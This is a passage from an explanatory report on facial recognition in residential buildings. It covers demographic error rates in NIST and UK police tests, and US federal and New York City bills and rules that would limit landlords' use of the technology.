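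Errors have fallen much more than the relative gap in false matches between groups. Among the ten best systems in March 2025, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. In Grother's example of men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm confused two Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons and two Ghanaian men about once in 1,550.

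These ratios should be read with caution. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and results for West Africans may not hold for Black New Yorkers. Cameras vary between countries, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a facial recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. He has a commercial interest, and the Federation reports no data behind his figure, whereas NIST compares more than a billion pairs of portraits. But the people in each pair match in age, sex and region, which makes them harder to tell apart than two random people, so the figure of 23 may not apply to everyday use.

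None of these results is close to the 40 percent that Nkonde gave CNN. The worst result the Federation cites for the leading system of 2025 is a false match rate of about 2 percent, or one in 50 comparisons, for West African women over 65. If Nkonde meant false non-matches, a Black resident who came home twice a day would be refused entry at least once on nearly two days in three, too often for a landlord to keep using the system for long.

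### The British police tests

In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) of version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial recognition algorithm, which police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the algorithm returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database, but was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances".

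Press reports in the AI Incident Database quote NPL's figures for searches on people who were not in the database being searched, with the software at a lower setting. These searches produced a false match for 0.04 percent of White subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects was well over 100 times the rate for White subjects, and it was especially high for Black women.

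The gap depended partly on a choice by the police. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces successfully argued against a more accurate version because it gave them fewer potential suspects. A landlord could be similarly tempted to loosen the threshold, since that brings fewer complaints from people stuck outside. Outsiders may not find out about such bias. The Home Office had draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

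Newer software did better. Cognitec said that later versions had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has bought an Idemia algorithm as a replacement, and the Home Office's second *Summary* (2025) reports settings with high accuracy and no significant demographic variation. In 2026, NPL's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reported a similar result for a system that scans passers-by, at the two stricter of three thresholds. The lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the error rates are equal, because a strict threshold may produce too few false matches to reveal even a large ratio between groups. Still, what matters most to the people affected is that there are few false matches.

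### Which error residents would face

Suppose a building has 2,000 enrolled residents and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison. A stranger then has about a 2 percent chance of matching somebody. At ten times that false match rate, the low end of NIST's 2019 range, the chance is about 18 percent. If residents try to enter 4,000 times a day and the false non-match rate is 1 percent, the door refuses residents 40 times a day.

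Lockouts would be much more common than false matches. If ten strangers a day scanned their faces at the door, it would admit one every five days at the lower rate and nearly two a day at the higher. Grother and colleagues point out that impostors almost never try some entrances, so only the false non-match rate matters there. They add that a second attempt often works, though it may not if the doorway is dark. Black and White residents would therefore both be more likely to be locked out than to benefit or suffer from a false match. The racial difference would be larger for false matches than for lockouts.

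This confusion can also affect residents who get in. When the software fails to match a resident with her own template, it may match her with a neighbor's. In the example, this would happen in about one of the 40 failed entries a day at the lower rate and about seven at the higher rate. The door opens, so she doesn't notice that the log has recorded the wrong person. Such mistakes are more likely among relatives, because siblings and twins produce high similarity scores. Several generations of the same families live in Atlantic Plaza Towers, as Nkonde notes in *Anti-Blackness in Policy Making*. Where management already fines tenants based on camera pictures, a wrong name in the log could do more harm than waiting a minute outside.

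NIST warns that a search magnifies the gap when the affected group is well represented both in the database and among the people at the camera. At Atlantic Plaza, the system would have compared most residents with other Black women. A manager who noticed the false matches could raise the threshold, but this would lock out more residents. So the lawyers could have been right about lockouts after all, though for a less direct reason than the one they had in mind.

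### StoneLock's claim to be blind to race

In 2020 Yanik Brunet, StoneLock's general manager, said that the company's technology "does not discern between gender, race, age or ethnicity". He was promoting StoneLock GO, a newer infrared product, in Biometric Update's *StoneLock GM discusses privacy features in biometric property technology*, and added that a user's attributes don't affect whether it can verify them. The first statement may well be true, but the second is a claim about error rates, and Brunet gave no error rates to support it.

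Facial recognition software can make more errors for one race than another without labeling anyone's race. It learns from example faces which features separate one person from another. If the examples include few Black people, it learns less about how Black people differ from each other, and their templates end up closer together. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme case of an algorithm trained on images of only one Black person, which would probably associate dark skin with that individual. It would then tend to confuse other Black people with them.

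Near-infrared light could help with one problem, since a device that supplies its own light depends less on the lamps in the lobby. This might reduce false non-matches without making the templates any more distinct. NIST's findings about ordinary photographs can't settle the question for StoneLock in either direction. A proper test would enroll people from each group, keep the threshold fixed, and report both error rates for each. (Brunet also described the system as opt-in, which Nelson's plan was not.)

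### What better accuracy would settle

Defenders of the technology can argue that a large ratio between two tiny error rates hardly matters. With a false match rate of one in a million, the illustrative building would admit a stranger 0.2 percent of the time. If the false match rate were 23 times higher, it would do so only about 4.5 percent of the time. With one false non-match in 500, the 40 daily refusals would fall to eight. Developers can also reduce the ratio. The Federation of American Scientists found that some companies had done so within two or three years, although others had not improved and a few had got worse. A landlord who bought one of the best systems and had it tested on site could answer much of the lawyers' discrimination argument.

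Testing on site would be essential. When the best mugshot system matched kiosk pictures with visa photographs, it missed about one person in 30, which would mean more than 130 refusals a day in the example.

Better accuracy would not help tenants who object to the log itself. At one miss in 500, management would have the right name for about 3,992 of 4,000 entries every day. McElroy told Documented in 2026 that false matches could lead to calls to the police, but also worried about landlords "detecting really minor violations" and using them for fines or evictions. Greater accuracy would make false matches rarer, but it would also make minor violations easier to detect. Outside housing, Madison Square Garden's controlling shareholder, James Dolan, has used correct facial recognition matches to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing him.

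## The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act and the rules that exist

The bill that Yvette Clarke introduced in July 2019 would have banned facial recognition, however accurate, from most federally subsidized housing. Her current version covers more housing but forbids less. Congress has not passed any version, so the main rules for landlords today are conditions on federal grants and, in New York City, a 2021 law on tenants' data.

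### What the 2025 bill would forbid

Clarke introduced the current bill, H.R. 3060, the *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025*, on April 29, 2025. Starting one year after enactment, the owner of a covered apartment could not use certain technologies, or authorize anyone else to use them, in the apartment or in "any building or grounds" containing it. "Owner" means anyone with the legal right to lease or sublease homes, including private landlords, cooperatives, federal agencies and public housing agencies. The bill names three kinds of technology:

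- Facial recognition technology, which helps to identify people by their faces. The definition also takes in software that logs features of a face, head or body to infer someone's emotions, associations, activities or location, even if it never works out who they are.
- Physical biometric recognition, which uses DNA, fingerprints, palmprints, irises or retinas.
- Remote biometric recognition, which uses a person's gait, voice or another unchangeable characteristic that a device can pick up from a distance.

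An apartment is covered if it, or the housing project it belongs to, receives assistance under any of ten federal programs. The best known are public housing and Section 8. The others are the HOME program, homeless assistance, the Housing Trust Fund, supportive housing for elderly people, supportive housing for people with disabilities, housing for people with AIDS, and separate programs for Native Americans and Native Hawaiians. A federal guarantee of the landlord's mortgage doesn't count as assistance.

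The ban applies only to use "for the purposes of surveillance", or to any other use that harms a tenant's ability to "fairly access affordable housing that is free from bias and discrimination". The bill doesn't define surveillance, so a landlord could argue that a camera that opens the front door only controls access. Tenants could answer that a system that records a name and a time at every entry is surveillance, even if it also controls access. If a court sided with the landlord, tenants would have to prove the harm to fair access, most likely by showing that the system denied entry to some groups more often than others, which gets harder as the software improves.

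The bill would also require HUD to publish a report within a year on these technologies in covered housing. HUD would have to describe any known use over the previous five years, its purpose, its effects on tenants, and who lives in and around the buildings. It would also have to assess how wider use could affect privacy, civil rights and fair housing.

### How the bill changed

The limiting phrase first appeared in September 2023, in the *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2023*, which also raised the number of programs from four to ten. The *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* (H.R. 4008) and the *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2021* would have banned owners of covered housing from using the three technologies at all.

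| Version | Forbidden use | Programs | Section 8 housing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4008, July 2019 | Any | 4 | Project-based only | 1 year |
| Discussion draft, October 2019 | Any | 4 | Project-based only | 6 months |
| Senate bill, October 2019 | Any | 4 | Project-based only | 6 months |
| H.R. 4360, July 2021 | Any | 4 | Project-based only | 1 year |
| H.R. 5358, September 2023 | Surveillance, or harm to fair access | 10 | All | 1 year |
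| H.R. 3060, April 2025 | Surveillance, or harm to fair access | 10 | All | 1 year |

The sponsors don't seem to have explained the limit publicly. It may have come from a letter that Representatives Maxine Waters and Ayanna Pressley sent to HUD in May 2023. According to Tech Brew (2023), they asked the department to prohibit facial recognition in public and assisted housing "for surveillance purposes", and Pressley cosponsored the narrower bill less than four months later. A flat ban could also have covered harmless uses, such as a fingerprint lock on the management office. But Yvette Clarke's office (2025) still announced the latest version as a prohibition on the technology in most federally funded public housing and did not mention the limit.

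H.R. 3060 contains no penalty and gives tenants no right to sue. An October 2019 discussion draft of the *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* would have required owners to delete the data they had already collected and notify the residents concerned. It would also have required HUD to respond to complaints and take action against owners who did not comply. The three later House bills include none of these requirements. HUD would still have some power over public housing agencies. It told a federal commission in 2024 that it can give an agency that misuses grant money between 30 and 120 days to correct the problem, and can then impose sanctions. It is much less clear how HUD would enforce the ban against a private landlord.

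### Support in Congress

Clarke, Pressley and Rashida Tlaib have introduced the bill together all four times. The 2019 version had ten cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* (2019). The 2021 version had five, according to BillTrack50 (2021). Senator Cory Booker introduced a Senate version of the 2019 bill that October. According to EPIC's *Senator Booker Introduces Legislation Banning Face Surveillance in Public Housing* (2019), he called for better safeguards and more research before anyone tested the technology on people in public housing.

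The House bills all went to the Financial Services Committee and got no further. Democrats controlled the House until January 2023 and Waters herself chaired the committee, so Republican opposition can't fully explain this. GovInfo's (2025) official record of H.R. 3060, last updated that October, shows no action since the bill was referred to the committee on the day Clarke introduced it. Two more Democrats, Becca Balint and Delia Ramirez, had joined as cosponsors by then. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

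The sponsors' case has changed less than the technology. In 2019 Rep. Yvette Clarke said that Congress could discuss using biometrics in public housing "only once we address these bias and privacy concerns", according to her office. In 2025 she called facial recognition "too inaccurate and too defective" to trust. The accuracy argument is weaker against the best current systems than it was in 2019. Pressley's objection, that the technology adds to the surveillance and criminalization of people of color, doesn't depend on error rates.

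### Atlantic Plaza Towers under the bill

The 2019 version of the bill might not have protected the Brownsville tenants. It covered only project-based Section 8, in which the subsidy belongs to particular apartments, and not Section 8 vouchers, which tenants use to rent from private landlords and can take with them when they move. Nkonde writes that some residents of the towers receive Section 8 assistance but doesn't specify which kind. If they had vouchers, passing the bill would not have stopped Nelson Management from installing its system.

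The 2025 text refers to Section 8 rental assistance in general, which appears to include vouchers. If it does, Nelson Management would be an owner, because private companies count, and an apartment rented with a voucher would be a covered unit. The ban would then apply to the whole building, so one Section 8 household could protect hundreds of neighbors who receive no federal aid.

This reading could fail for several reasons. The building might have no Section 8 tenants when the landlord installs the system, or the last of them might move out later. A court could decide that a voucher assists the tenant, not the apartment. The landlord could also cite the limiting phrase and argue that the entrance system was not surveillance. That argument would have been hard to sustain in Brownsville, given how management had already used its cameras, but a landlord without that history would have a better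 chance.

### Federal rules today

HUD has no regulations specifically on facial recognition, but in April 2023 it stopped public housing agencies from buying the technology with one type of grant. HUD's *Emergency Safety and Security Grants Annual Funding Notification and Application Process* (2023) lists "automated surveillance and facial recognition technology" among the things these grants cannot pay for. The notice says it stays in effect until HUD amends, replaces or rescinds it, and HUD (2024) was still applying it in the following year's grant round. No replacement has come to light since, so the restriction probably still stands.

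The restriction is narrow. The grants are worth at most $250,000 per agency per year and can still pay for ordinary security cameras and license plate readers. An agency could buy cameras with a safety grant and later add face-matching software with other money. HUD's *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024) confirmed that, apart from this restriction, agencies could buy surveillance equipment with HUD grants and set their own policies for using it. The department said it was exploring similar limits for other grants.

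HUD has also advised agencies on surveillance. In a September 2023 letter, Monocchio (2023), who then ran its public housing office, asked them to balance security against residents' privacy. He reported "verified instances" in which agencies had over-monitored residents and punished them. He wrote that agencies should use surveillance only to identify threats to residents' safety, and should not evict people for minor offenses that pose no threat to neighbors. This is close to what the Brownsville tenants wanted from their landlord, but the letter does not name facial recognition, creates no penalty, and went only to public housing agencies.

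The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed ten of the agencies for *Rental Housing* (2025), and all ten said they would benefit from more direction on facial recognition. Six were unsure how to obtain consent. They asked whether a posted sign was enough, whether they needed a signature before adding someone's face to a database, and what to do if a tenant refused. Five wanted guidance on managing the data, such as how long to keep pictures after a tenant moves out, and only one asked for help with accuracy.

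HUD at first told GAO that it did not plan to issue more guidance, because it wanted to preserve the agencies' autonomy and would have to survey about 3,300 of them to learn their needs. GAO answered that the risks were well documented and no survey was necessary. But in December 2025, according to GAO, HUD said it would write guidance on permitted uses, consent, data and accuracy, though it gave no date.

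### Facial recognition in public housing

Nobody knows how many of the more than 2,700 public housing agencies use facial recognition. HUD doesn't keep a list of those that do, and it doesn't collect agencies' surveillance records. University of Michigan researchers wrote in 2024 that agencies were "rapidly moving" to install camera systems with facial recognition and AI tools, but there is no national count to check this against.

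In 2023, The Washington Post identified 13 cities that had used HUD grants in recent years to buy cameras capable of facial recognition, according to Multifamily Dive. Seven of the cities did not intend to use that feature. Counting capable cameras can therefore greatly overstate the use of facial recognition, but a city that already owns them may need little more than a policy change to start using it.

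Agencies use facial recognition mainly to control who enters a building, according to GAO's interviews, and all ten agencies interviewed said that it can improve safety by keeping out people who might commit crimes. GAO chose agencies that differed in size, region and use of the technology, so their answers can't be generalized to the rest. But if the main use is controlling entry, and a court decides that this is not surveillance, the limiting phrase in H.R. 3060 could exempt most of what the bill was meant to stop.

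### New York City's tenant data law

The Tenant Data Privacy Act, which the New York City Council passed in 2021, applies to private landlords whose apartment buildings have electronic entry systems, from key fobs to face scanners. Owners need a tenant's express consent, in writing or through a mobile app, before collecting the data the system will use to recognize them. They must destroy entry records within 90 days, but they may keep a current tenant's face template for as long as the tenant uses the system. Owners may not sell the data or use entry records to harass or evict tenants.

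Nelson's original plan, which let nobody opt out, would have been hard to reconcile with the consent rule. The law is weaker on enforcement by tenants. They can sue over an unlawful sale of their data, for their losses or for $200 to $1,000 each, but not over breaches of the other rules. For example, a tenant who suspects that management is using the entry log to build an eviction case can't sue under the law.

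The law also lets landlords share data when another law requires it. In 2019 the Brownsville tenants' lawyers asked whether immigration agents could get such records. The question has become more pressing because Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has subpoenaed landlords for tenants' information, sometimes without legal justification, according to Associated Press reporting cited by Documented. A landlord who receives such a demand may not know whether the law requires him to comply.

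The city still doesn't count the buildings that use facial recognition. Besides the 182 past listings that advertised it, StreetEasy had more than 900 available apartments with a "virtual doorman" in August 2026, but only some of these systems use biometrics. Landlords have installed facial recognition mostly in expensive buildings, though McElroy thinks there are very likely more cases in low-income areas than anyone has documented. The city has supported at least one installation in low-income housing. In February 2019, its housing agencies and a developer announced a facial recognition system for a 154-unit Bronx complex for low-income tenants and homeless veterans, according to Gothamist's *Congress To Consider Bill Banning Facial Recognition From Public Housing* (2019).

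### The proposed bans in New York

State Senator Brad Hoylman and Assemblywoman Latrice Walker proposed a simpler rule in 2019. Their bill would have barred all residential landlords in New York State from using facial recognition, whether or not they received a federal subsidy, so it would have covered Atlantic Plaza Towers without any argument about vouchers. The state has not adopted such a ban, and landlords in New York City still advertise the technology.

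The City Council is considering a similar ban. Councilmember Pierina Sanchez introduced Int 428-2026 in January 2026, after versions from 2023 (Int 1024) and 2024 (Int 425) failed. The bill would forbid the owner of an apartment building to install, activate or use biometric technology that identifies tenants or their guests, according to intro.nyc's *Limiting the use of facial recognition technology in residential buildings* (2026). Unlike H.R. 3060, it has no exception for uses other than surveillance. It would take effect after 120 days but would not affect existing contracts, so some landlords who already have a system could keep it.

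The Council's technology committee heard the bill on March 2, 2026, together with Int 213-2026, which would stop stores, arenas and other businesses from using biometrics to identify customers. The city's technology office took no position on either bill. One of its officials admitted that it could not see every use of biometric data by the city's own agencies, as Biometric Update's *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance* reported.

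By mid-August, the business bill had 28 sponsors, a majority of the Council, and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, according to Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*. Sanchez's companion bill had neither a majority nor the administration's support. (Lane describes that bill as a limit on selling and sharing data, which doesn't match the summary of Int 428.) The business bill had apparently still not passed by November 13, when the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, or S.T.O.P., was urging the Council to ban facial recognition in businesses. There has been no report of a vote on the residential ban. New Yorkers may therefore get protection at Madison Square Garden before they get it in the lobbies of their own buildings, even though moving is much harder than avoiding an arena.

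### Consent or a ban

The Real Estate Board of New York, the city's main real estate trade association, opposes the residential ban. In *The Real Estate Board of New York to The City Council Committee*, its director of policy, Avery (2026), accepted that biometrics raise privacy and bias concerns but argued for regulating how landlords collect, use and share the data. He wrote that tenants should have to consent and that "the tenant should make that decision." He argued that the technology could be especially useful where there was a history of domestic violence, an order of protection or another known threat.

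For tenants, Avery's proposal is close to what the 2021 law already requires. It would let people who like the convenience keep it, which a ban would not. A Queens landlord proposed a similar optional system in 2019. But Avery's domestic violence example is hard to reconcile with requiring consent. To recognize a dangerous former partner, the system would need a template of someone who is unlikely to have agreed to provide one, and it would have to compare other visitors' faces with that template. Even a system for residents alone may scan people who refused to enroll, because it has to examine their faces to identify them. A system that starts only when someone presses a button would avoid this.

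Tenants' advocates make a more basic objection that consent means little when the person asking for it controls your home. At a Council hearing in April 2026, legal and immigrant rights groups described a rise in complaints about landlords who reported tenants to ICE or threatened to. Ibrahim Ramoul, a housing attorney at Make the Road NY, told Documented that landlords used such threats to evict tenants illegally or get more rent from them. A tenant who fears being reported may sign a consent form because refusing seems dangerous. William Owen of S.T.O.P. concluded that landlords should not have access to residents' facial recognition data at all.

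Consent also can't undo a leak. In June 2026 hackers stole data from Madison Square Garden and published 45 gigabytes of it, including facial recognition records, after the Garden did not pay a ransom. A landlord's database would be far smaller, but it would connect each face to a home address.

This objection is strongest where refusing would leave tenants worse off, and regulation could reduce that harm. The law could guarantee everyone an ordinary key to the same door, forbid landlords to ask why someone wants one, and let tenants sue over any misuse of their data. But tenants would have to notice violations and take their landlord to court. Under a ban, an inspector would only have to check whether the building had a biometric system.
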